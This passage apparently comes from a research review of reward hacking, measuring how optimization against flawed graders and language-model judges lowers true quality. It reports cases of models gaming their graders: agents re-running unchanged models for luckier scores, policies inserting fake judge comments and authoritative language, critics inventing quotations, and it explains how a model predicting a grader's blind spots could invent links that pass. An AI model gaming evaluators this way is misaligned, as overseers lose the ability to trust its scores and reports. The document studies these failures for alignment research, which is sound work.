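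The agents used PGR to decide which ideas to keep, and calculating PGR requires correct labels. On a task that people can't check, nobody could compare hundreds of versions of a method against the right answers. The transfer tests are closer to that situation than the 0.97 result is, although they still allowed some adjustment of settings. Their results ranged from near-complete recovery on mathematics to a loss on coding.

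The mathematics result is the best reason to think that the agents found a real improvement. They developed the method on chat data, so its score of 0.94 on mathematics can't come from choosing lucky seeds on the chat test. The method could still rely on a shortcut that also works on new data. Wen and colleagues found that solutions exploiting patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder test examples from a different source.

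A better design would hide some scores from the agents. *AIRA_2* (2026), a system of AI research agents, uses one part of its data to guide the search, another to choose the final solution, and a third, whose scores the agents never see, to test it. The agents therefore can't use the final test scores to select solutions, but this doesn't remove a shortcut that all three parts share. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the experiment as an example of agents optimizing alignment metrics. They argue that at this stage people still have to judge whether the agents have improved the underlying property or only the metric.

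In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Anthropic researchers Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a different problem, reducing failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents improved models on several benchmarks at once, and the researchers then tested the results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On that benchmark, the top-scoring method for each of the ten failures still beat the untrained model. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those re-ran an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues warn that their best scores are biased upwards, because each is the highest of about 150 noisy measurements. The improvement did not generalize when agents optimized only one benchmark, and the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment had optimized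 only one task, chat preferences.

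## What changes when a flawed grader supplies the reward

In Anthropic's experiment, choosing the luckiest of many random seeds raised scores without improving the method. Using a supervisor's judgments as a reward causes a similar selection, so a mistake too rare to matter in a set of labels can come to dominate the policy's behaviour.

### The same flaw in labels and in rewards

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers cite a source that doesn't exist. The grader can't look up sources and scores these answers above every sound one, but it judges all other answers perfectly.

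If the grader only supplies labels, its errors do little damage. When it marks answers as good or bad, it mislabels only the 1% with invented sources. A student that copies the labels perfectly therefore loses one percentage point of accuracy, and a student that doesn't learn this error loses less. If the labels compare two answers, about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one answer with invented sources, so the loss is at most about two points.

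Now suppose a developer uses the same grader to choose among answers. The policy writes n answers to each request, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The winner has an invented source unless all n answers are free of them. Each answer is free of them with probability 0.99, so

share of winners with an invented source = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This share is 1% for n = 1, 15% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 100.

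Choosing among answers also helps, because it picks out the better ones among the sound answers. To show both effects, the table assumes that the true quality of sound answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an answer with an invented source has quality −2.

| n | Winners with an invented source | Average quality of the best answer when all n are sound | Average quality of the winner |
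|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.77 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.51 | −0.35 |

The grader's score, the proxy reward, rises with n throughout the table. True quality, the gold reward, rises at first and then falls below its starting value. This is overoptimization, in which further gains in proxy reward lower the gold reward.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. The standard objective, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, is to maximize

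average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting policy

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the grader gives every sound answer the same score and every answer with an invented source one point more. The policy then has no reason to change its mix of answers within either group, so only the share q of answers with invented sources matters. The best q maximizes

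q − λ [q ln(q/0.01) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.99)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = (0.01/0.99) × e^(1/λ)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of an invented source, which start at 1 to 99, by e^(1/λ).

| Penalty weight λ | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Share with invented sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.075 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 222 | 99.6% |

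The share rises so steeply because halving the penalty weight squares the multiplier. Doubling the grader's error has the same effect, so a margin of 2 at a weight of 0.2 also gives 99.6%. These are the shares at the optimum, so a training run that stops early can end with far fewer invented sources.

### Why optimization amplifies the flaw

The flaw is the same in all three cases. A labeller sees a fixed set of examples, so invented sources stay at 1% of what it judges. But in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the scores determine which answers the developer keeps or the policy gives more often.

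Overrating also matters much more than underrating. Suppose the grader has a second flaw and gives its lowest scores to another 1% of answers, which are sound but oddly formatted. Each flaw lowers the grader's accuracy as a labeller by one point. In best-of-100 sampling, however, the first flaw ruins most of the winners, while the second has almost no effect because the developer still has about 99 other answers to choose from. The second would do serious harm only if the best answers tended to have the odd format.

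Repeated training also makes the patterns the grader rewards more frequent. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, so 1% of its samples still contain an invented source on each new request. But if the developer trains the policy to imitate its best-of-16 winners and then repeats the procedure, the share of winners with an invented source rises from 15% in the first round to 92% in the second.

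Reinforcement learning does this continuously. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that an answer's own contribution to its growth depends on the product of how often the policy gives it and how far its reward exceeds the policy's current average. If we treat the two groups in the example as two single answers, this product is 0.01 × 0.99 at the start. Once half the answers have invented sources, it is 0.5 × 0.5, about 25 times as large. With no KL penalty, the share of answers with invented sources takes about seven times as long to rise from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%. A developer who checks a small sample of answers may see nothing unusual for most of a run.

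### What a policy that can predict the grader adds

The policy doesn't need to know about the flaw or intend anything for this arithmetic to hold. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes each answer as it would without a grader, and the developer keeps the one the grader scores highest. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for the score. A policy may therefore cite invented sources 99.6% of the time without trying to deceive anyone.

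However, blind selection can favour a flawed answer only if the policy produces one. If one answer in a million has the flaw, best-of-100 sampling returns a flawed answer about 0.01% of the time. Under the KL penalty, the optimal policy produces one about 0.015% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.2, and about 2% of the time with a weight of 0.1.

A policy that can predict the grader's scores doesn't face the same limit. It could draft 100 answers in its reasoning and submit the one it predicts will score highest, which amounts to a best-of-100 search within a single attempt. It could also work out an exploit it has never tried. For example, a model that knows the grader can't open links can infer that an invented link will pass, and it could then use the same exploit on any other grader with that limitation. Prediction raises the starting frequency in the calculation, so a flaw that was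 once too rare to matter becomes common enough for training to amplify.

The human simulator relies on the same ability to predict what the grader will say, but here the model applies it to answers it chooses itself. A model with this ability doesn't have to exploit the grader, but the reward favours doing so whenever a flawed answer scores higher than an honest one. Wang and colleagues argue that models trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this strategy then carries over to other tasks. They are interpreting other groups' experiments, and their claim is stronger than the arithmetic supports.

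### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the foundational measurement of how true quality changes as a policy is optimized against a flawed grader. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define what counts as good. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against the proxies, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

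One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the winning answers, from a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and a proxy with 12 million.

| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
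| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picks the right answer at n = 10 and a tornado at n = 100. Gold scores for single questions fluctuate like this, and the pattern is clear only in averages over many questions. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scores the pothole above the sponge. These mistakes don't affect the measurement, because the experiment defines the gold score as the truth, but nobody measured what people would have thought of these answers.

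### The fitted curves

On average, the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curve with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted numbers:

best-of-n: gold reward = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (α − β log d)

In both formulas, α gives the early improvement and β determines how quickly it turns into a decline. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at e, or about 2.7, times that distance. Since the KL divergence is d squared, a developer loses the whole gain at four times the peak's KL divergence in best-of-n, or about 7.4 times in reinforcement learning.

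Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. For comparison, shifting a policy entirely to a pattern that began as 1% of its answers takes only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

Larger proxies performed better, with higher peaks and a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

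Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. KL divergence is therefore a useful measure of optimization within one method but a poor way to compare optimization between methods.

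A KL penalty increased the proxy reward the policy reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold reward. Its effect was like stopping training early. This fits the invented-source example, where the penalty applies to every departure from the starting policy, whether it improves the answer or just hides its flaws better. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

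### What changing the policy's size did

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the 12-million-parameter proxy and found that the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. One would expect it to do so if more capable policies were better at finding a grader's mistakes. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The results were similar with a proxy of 3 billion parameters.

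The calculation above suggests one explanation. Under blind selection, the outcome depends on how often the policy initially produces overrated answers and how much the grader overrates them. Policy size matters only if it changes one of these, and two policies trained on the same demonstrations may produce overrated answers about equally often. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that a larger policy may simply be a more accurate model of the human demonstrations it learned from.

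This is weak evidence about capability in general. Gao and colleagues tried only two model sizes, a factor of five apart, and acknowledge that they could have missed a trend. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### Where the decline comes from

Random errors in the grader can't easily explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, this much extra gold score:

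variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, each point of proxy reward gained raises the gold score by two thirds of a point on average. Some of the optimization is wasted on noise, but the gold score keeps rising. The observed decline must therefore come from another cause, or from noise with more frequent extreme values.

Gao and colleagues expect that the main cause is optimization moving answers away from the ones the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, a preference for length would be correct on those answers and become a mistake only when the policy wrote much longer ones. Their explanation is an interpretation of the curves, and they did not measure the different causes separately.

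One remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current answers and retrain the proxy. If α and β stay the same and the distances from each round add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run of length d into k such rounds raises the final gold reward by β d log k and puts the peak k times as far away. They expected this result to break down for large k and did not test it. Relabelling also wouldn't correct mistakes the labellers make, because the new labels would contain them too. The experiment leaves out such mistakes, since its gold labels are never wrong.

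Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy straight from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

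### How much optimization a set of labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the improvement over the starting policy is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request, and σ is the spread of the gold reward. The reason for the limit is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. The best that anyone can do with them is to pick the top answer from that set, and the expected maximum of many bell-curve draws grows very slowly with their number.

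More data therefore helps only a little. If p = 1 and K is large enough, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 10%. The useful KL divergence also grows with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons increase it by about 2.3 nats. Optimizing past that point risks overoptimization with no prospect of a larger gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But the labels came from the gold reward model, and any errors in them were random noise. The formula doesn't account for a weak supervisor's systematic mistakes, and labels that contain them presumably support less optimization.

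### Weakly trained reward models on unfamiliar answers

If the decline comes from answers unlike the grader's training data, it matters how well a weakly trained reward model scores such answers. Burns and colleagues found that students recovered little of the performance gap on reward modelling even when the test data resembled the training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines the harder case, where the test data differs from the training data.

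Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpful replies and three about harmless ones. After the usual weak-to-strong training on one dataset, they tested the student on that dataset and the other two in the same category, without further training. They did this with two pairs of models, from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset.

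| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, plain fine-tuning | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, confidence loss | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Strong ceiling, trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

On HelpSteer3 itself, the plain student beat its supervisor and reached almost 76%. It also beat its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful, but its 54.4% there is not much better than chance. A developer who looked only at HelpSteer3 would have missed this weak result. The two datasets are very different, with preferred replies averaging 389 tokens (pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

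Weak labels account for only part of the drop. The same large model scored 72.6% when trained on Anthropic Helpful's own correct labels, about 18 points above the plain student. The strong ceiling, trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels, was already almost 12 points below that score, and the weak labels account for the remaining 6.6. This case was unusually bad. Across all 24 combinations of models and datasets, the plain students were an average of 6.4 points behind, with 5.2 due to the change of dataset and 1.2 due to the weak labels.

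With the confidence loss, the student did worse than its supervisor on HelpSteer3 but improved on both unfamiliar datasets. But on average across all combinations, the student was about as far behind on unfamiliar data as it was with plain fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues obtained better results by penalizing the student when its internal activations moved away from those of the pretrained model. The penalty cut the average loss due to weak labels to only 0.2 points, but the loss due to the change of dataset remained. They also had the Llama reward models choose the best of four UltraFeedback answers. With HelpSteer3 training, the plain student chose correctly 45% of the time and the penalized student 49%.

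No policy was trained against any of these reward models, so the results show weakness on unfamiliar answers but don't show exploitation. The test is harsher than reinforcement learning in one way, because the datasets also differ in their requests and in what their labellers preferred, so some of the "errors" reflect differences of taste. It is milder in another, because nobody picked the new answers for being overrated, whereas a policy under optimization moves towards overrated answers.

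### Errors that are harmless or even helpful

A grader's mistakes don't all lead to exploitation. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by what they do to a policy during reinforcement learning.

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets the highest reward | Harmful: the policy can end up giving it almost always |
| A common bad answer gets a middling reward | Harmful: training can stall on it |
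| A wrong reward is below the policy's starting average | Harmless, unless the answer is one of the best |
| A wrong reward goes to an answer the policy almost never gives | Harmless if training is short enough |
| A common, mediocre answer gets too low a reward | Can be helpful: training moves on to better answers |

Invented sources are an example of the error in the top row, and oddly formatted answers are an example of the error in the middle row. The longer training runs, the rarer an answer must be at the start for errors about it to be harmless. In Shang and colleagues' theorem, the permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially with training time. An error about answers that start at 1% probability may therefore have no effect in a short run but dominate a long one.

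More surprisingly, some grading errors can speed up training. Suppose the best answer to a request deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. The policy gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, so its average reward is −0.8. Training pushes each answer up in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. With accurate rewards, the push is 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018 for the best one, so the mediocre answer becomes dominant first. By then the best answer is even rarer and its reward is only about 0.2 above the average, so training raises its probability very slowly. A grader that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would avoid this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

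The same effect appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for following only one could lead the model to learn just the easy one, while giving credit only for following both could teach it both. But when the instructions were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work, and in some runs partial credit succeeded where the stricter reward failed.

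The theory covers only a very simple policy, a single request, and exact calculations instead of random samples, but it helps explain why a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models with 13 different reward models and compared the results with the reward models' accuracy. They also tried a modified accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ranking when the worse answers score below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

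A judge that is more accurate on a fixed set of examples can still be a worse grader in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared language-model judges of short stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once, but policies trained with the reasoning judges reached a lower peak in story quality in seven of eight comparisons. In one run, a policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a quality rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy reached with the same judge before the judge had any training in judging. However, the model that defined quality also answered without reasoning and may have favoured judges like itself. A limited follow-up that used a different model to measure quality was inconclusive.

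## Do more capable models exploit a grader more?

A more capable policy should be better at finding a grader's mistakes, and in early experiments with simple simulations, more capable policies often did more damage. The evidence from language models is more mixed. Gao and colleagues saw almost no difference between policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and experiments from 2026 suggest that the grader's weaknesses matter at least as much as the policy's size.

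### Larger policies and fixed scoring rules

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies. The policies were small neural networks, not language models, and a fixed formula supplied the reward. Across the four simulations, the researchers compared the true objectives with nine flawed proxies. Some proxies gave part of the objective too little weight, while others replaced that part with a related quantity or measured it in only one place.

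In one traffic task, the policy controls a car that has to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. The objective is a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller policies merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger policies kept the car stopped on the ramp.

Stopping on the ramp can raise the proxy reward, which is the average speed of all the cars. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and all 20 average 15 metres per second if the ramp car merges. If it stops instead, the other 19 can drive at 17, and the average over all 20 rises to 19 × 17 / 20 = 16.15, even though one car never arrives.

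Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. As the policies grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it dropped abruptly at a particular size, where the policy switched to a different strategy, as in the merging task. These switches, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, are a problem for safety testing because they are hard to predict from the results of smaller policies. The researchers tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy, but each of the three detectors they report did little better than guessing, or did worse, on at least one task.

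Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When a traffic policy could control its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training first improved both rewards, then lowered the true one. A COVID policy given more test results also did slightly worse on the true objective.

Some of these failures are open to interpretation, because the larger policies were better at what the researchers had asked for, and the harm came from what the proxy left out. The larger COVID policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it also counted political cost, which the proxy ignored. The larger insulin policies lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, so they did worse on a true reward that counted only money.

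Greater capability was also sometimes harmless. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger policies generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even after training, yet the larger policies still exploited the difference between them.

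These experiments changed only the policy, because the grader was a formula, which can't be made more or less capable. When the grader is a language model, researchers can vary its capability as well as the policy's, so it can be weaker or stronger than the policy it grades.

### Small policies trained against language-model judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) did this with grade-school mathematics problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang first fine-tuned them on 2,000 worked solutions, after which the smaller model answered 33% of 200 held-out problems correctly and the larger 61%. The judges were eight models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Wang trained policies against judges in 12 of the possible combinations, with two to four runs of each.

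The judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The reward was higher the more strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no". There was no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. Wang counted an answer as accepted if its score passed a threshold, set before training so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers.

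The table shows what happened to the smaller policy over 150 training steps with three Qwen2.5 judges, and in a control where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Source of the reward | Share of answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion judge | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| 3-billion judge | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| 7-billion judge | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
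| Correct answers | – | 0.33 → 0.32 |

By the end, the weakest of these judges accepted practically every answer, although 91% of them were wrong.

Average accuracy never rose by more than about 4 points during training in any of the 12 combinations. In the control, where the reward came from correct answers, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges were responsible for its lack of progress in the other runs. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points there, which is within the noise, so it might not have improved in 150 steps with any reward. But its fall to 0.09 did depend on the judge, because nothing similar happened in the control.

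Accuracy on the training problems did rise at first in 11 of the 12 combinations. During training, the policies picked their words partly at random. Wang checked four of the combinations and found that the reward had mostly made these sampled answers more like the one the policy already gave the highest probability, rather than teaching it new mathematics. Sampled answers to held-out problems improved too. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, their accuracy rose by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger one in the first 50 steps. The most likely answers, on which the accuracy figures above are based, hardly improved. The results therefore differ from the curves of Gao and colleagues, where optimization first made answers better and then worse.

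Most of the wrong answers the judges accepted looked like ordinary schoolwork. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the most accurate in the study, accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

A closer look at 220 accepted answers that the automatic check had counted as wrong showed a similar pattern. Of these, 127 followed a wrong plan, such as one that left out a step, 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and 28 were based on a misreading of the problem. The policies wrote fluent wrong solutions from the start, and training made them write more of the kind the judge accepted. They had not found a special phrase that fooled the judge.

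### The judge's accuracy or its advantage over the policy

Wang compares two accounts of what determines how quickly and how thoroughly a policy fools its judge. On the judge-accuracy account, the deciding factor is the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the capability-gap account, it is the judge's capability relative to the policy's, so the same judge should be safe with a weak policy and unsafe with a strong one.

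Weakening the judge can't distinguish these accounts, because it lowers both the judge's accuracy and its advantage over the policy. Researchers also need to vary the policy and compare cases where the accounts lead to different predictions.

Wang measured a judge's accuracy by its AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Wang calculated the AUC from the policy's own answers before training.

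The damage is the share of the judge's initial resistance that the policy has overcome:

fooled share = (share of wrong answers accepted now − share accepted at the start) / (1 − share accepted at the start)

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later, the fooled share is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5. The table gives the average fooled share over steps 101 to 150 and the typical number of steps before it reached 0.3.

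| Policy | Judge | AUC | Steps to 0.3 | Fooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 |
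| 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 34 | 0.80 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 |

Policies fooled the more accurate judges less often. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled share was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less often. Size predicted the fooled share poorly across families, where judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

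To compare the two accounts, Wang also needed a number for the judge's advantage:

advantage = log-odds of the judge's AUC − log-odds of the policy's accuracy

For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the judge's AUC of 0.844 corresponds to odds of 5.4 to 1, and the policy's accuracy of 0.33 corresponds to odds of about 0.49 to 1. The judge's advantage is ln 5.4 − ln 0.49 = 2.40. Before most of the runs, Wang chose two comparisons in which the judge with the larger advantage had the lower AUC.

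| Comparison | Policy and Qwen2.5 judge | Judge's advantage | Judge's AUC | Steps to a fooled share of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 |
| A | 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 |
| B | 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 |
| B | 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage was fooled more thoroughly by its policy, and sooner, by a factor of about 3.5 in comparison A and 1.9 in comparison B. Under the capability-gap account, that judge should have taken at least as long to fool as the other one.

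But the 12 combinations can't settle which account is right. The advantage is a function of the judge's AUC minus a constant for each policy, so both measures rank the smaller policy's seven judges in the same order, and the larger policy's five judges too. The measures can differ only in comparisons across policies, and there are only two policies. The fooled share correlated less strongly with the advantage (−0.30) than with AUC (−0.69), but the interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. For the speed of exploitation, neither measure had a correlation clearly different from zero. These intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the combinations as independent although many share a judge or a policy.

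Four judges graded both policies, so their results allow a more direct comparison. The larger policy's fooled share was slightly or clearly lower with three of them. It was higher with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.41 against 0.37, but the difference disappeared once Wang corrected for right answers that the automatic check had misread. Under that judge, the larger policy reached a fooled share of 0.5 sooner than the smaller one, but both reached 0.3 at about the same time. Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy took longer.

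In this comparison, all four judges had a smaller advantage over the larger policy and a lower AUC on its answers, presumably because a better solver's mistakes are harder to spot. Either measure would therefore predict more damage from the larger policy, but it did no more damage than the smaller one. The simplest explanation is that each judge had its own weaknesses that both policies could exploit. However, the policies differed in size by only a factor of three, and Wang acknowledges that testing two sizes can't rule out a threshold like the ones Pan and colleagues found.

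The study also covers only one type of problem and one way of asking the judge, which had to answer without reasoning first. Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction, and that he checked the numbers and sample answers himself.

### Judges weaker than the policy

The capability-gap account matters most when the judge is weaker than the policy, and Wang's experiment barely tests this case. Only the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge was smaller than its policy, and it was almost as good at the task, able to solve 58.5% of the held-out problems against the policy's 61%. The policy fooled it about as fast and as thoroughly as it fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. But the fooled share for the larger judge was already 0.97, so the smaller one could hardly have done worse. The two judges also belong to different model generations,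 which could hide an effect of size.

Wang cites *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) for the capability-gap view. The abstract of this Google DeepMind paper states that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". The judge does become weaker than the policy in the paper's experiments, but they don't test the claim directly because they never vary the policy's size.

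The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them. The policy started slightly below that and overtook the judge after a little training. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

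When the judge alone supplied the reward, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The policy learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to add comments that appeared to come from the judge or an opposing critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

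When Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it faster. This result fits the capability-gap and judge-accuracy accounts equally well, because a judge that can't reason is also less accurate. The result also agrees with Wang's finding that smaller judges in a model family are less robust. To separate the two accounts here, someone would have to train policies of several sizes against the same weak judge.

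A weak judge did better when the policy also used its ability to criticise solutions. In the paper's debate method, the same model also acts as a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong and earns more reward the less the judge believes the solution. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from correct answers. Kenton and colleagues say this recovers 45% of the performance gap, but they measure the gap from the policy trained without a critic, whereas the usual PGR measures it from the weak supervisor. With the weakened judge, adding a round in which the policy answered the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge.

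The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Under the weakened judge, the critic still often invented quotations or accused the solver of misreading the problem.

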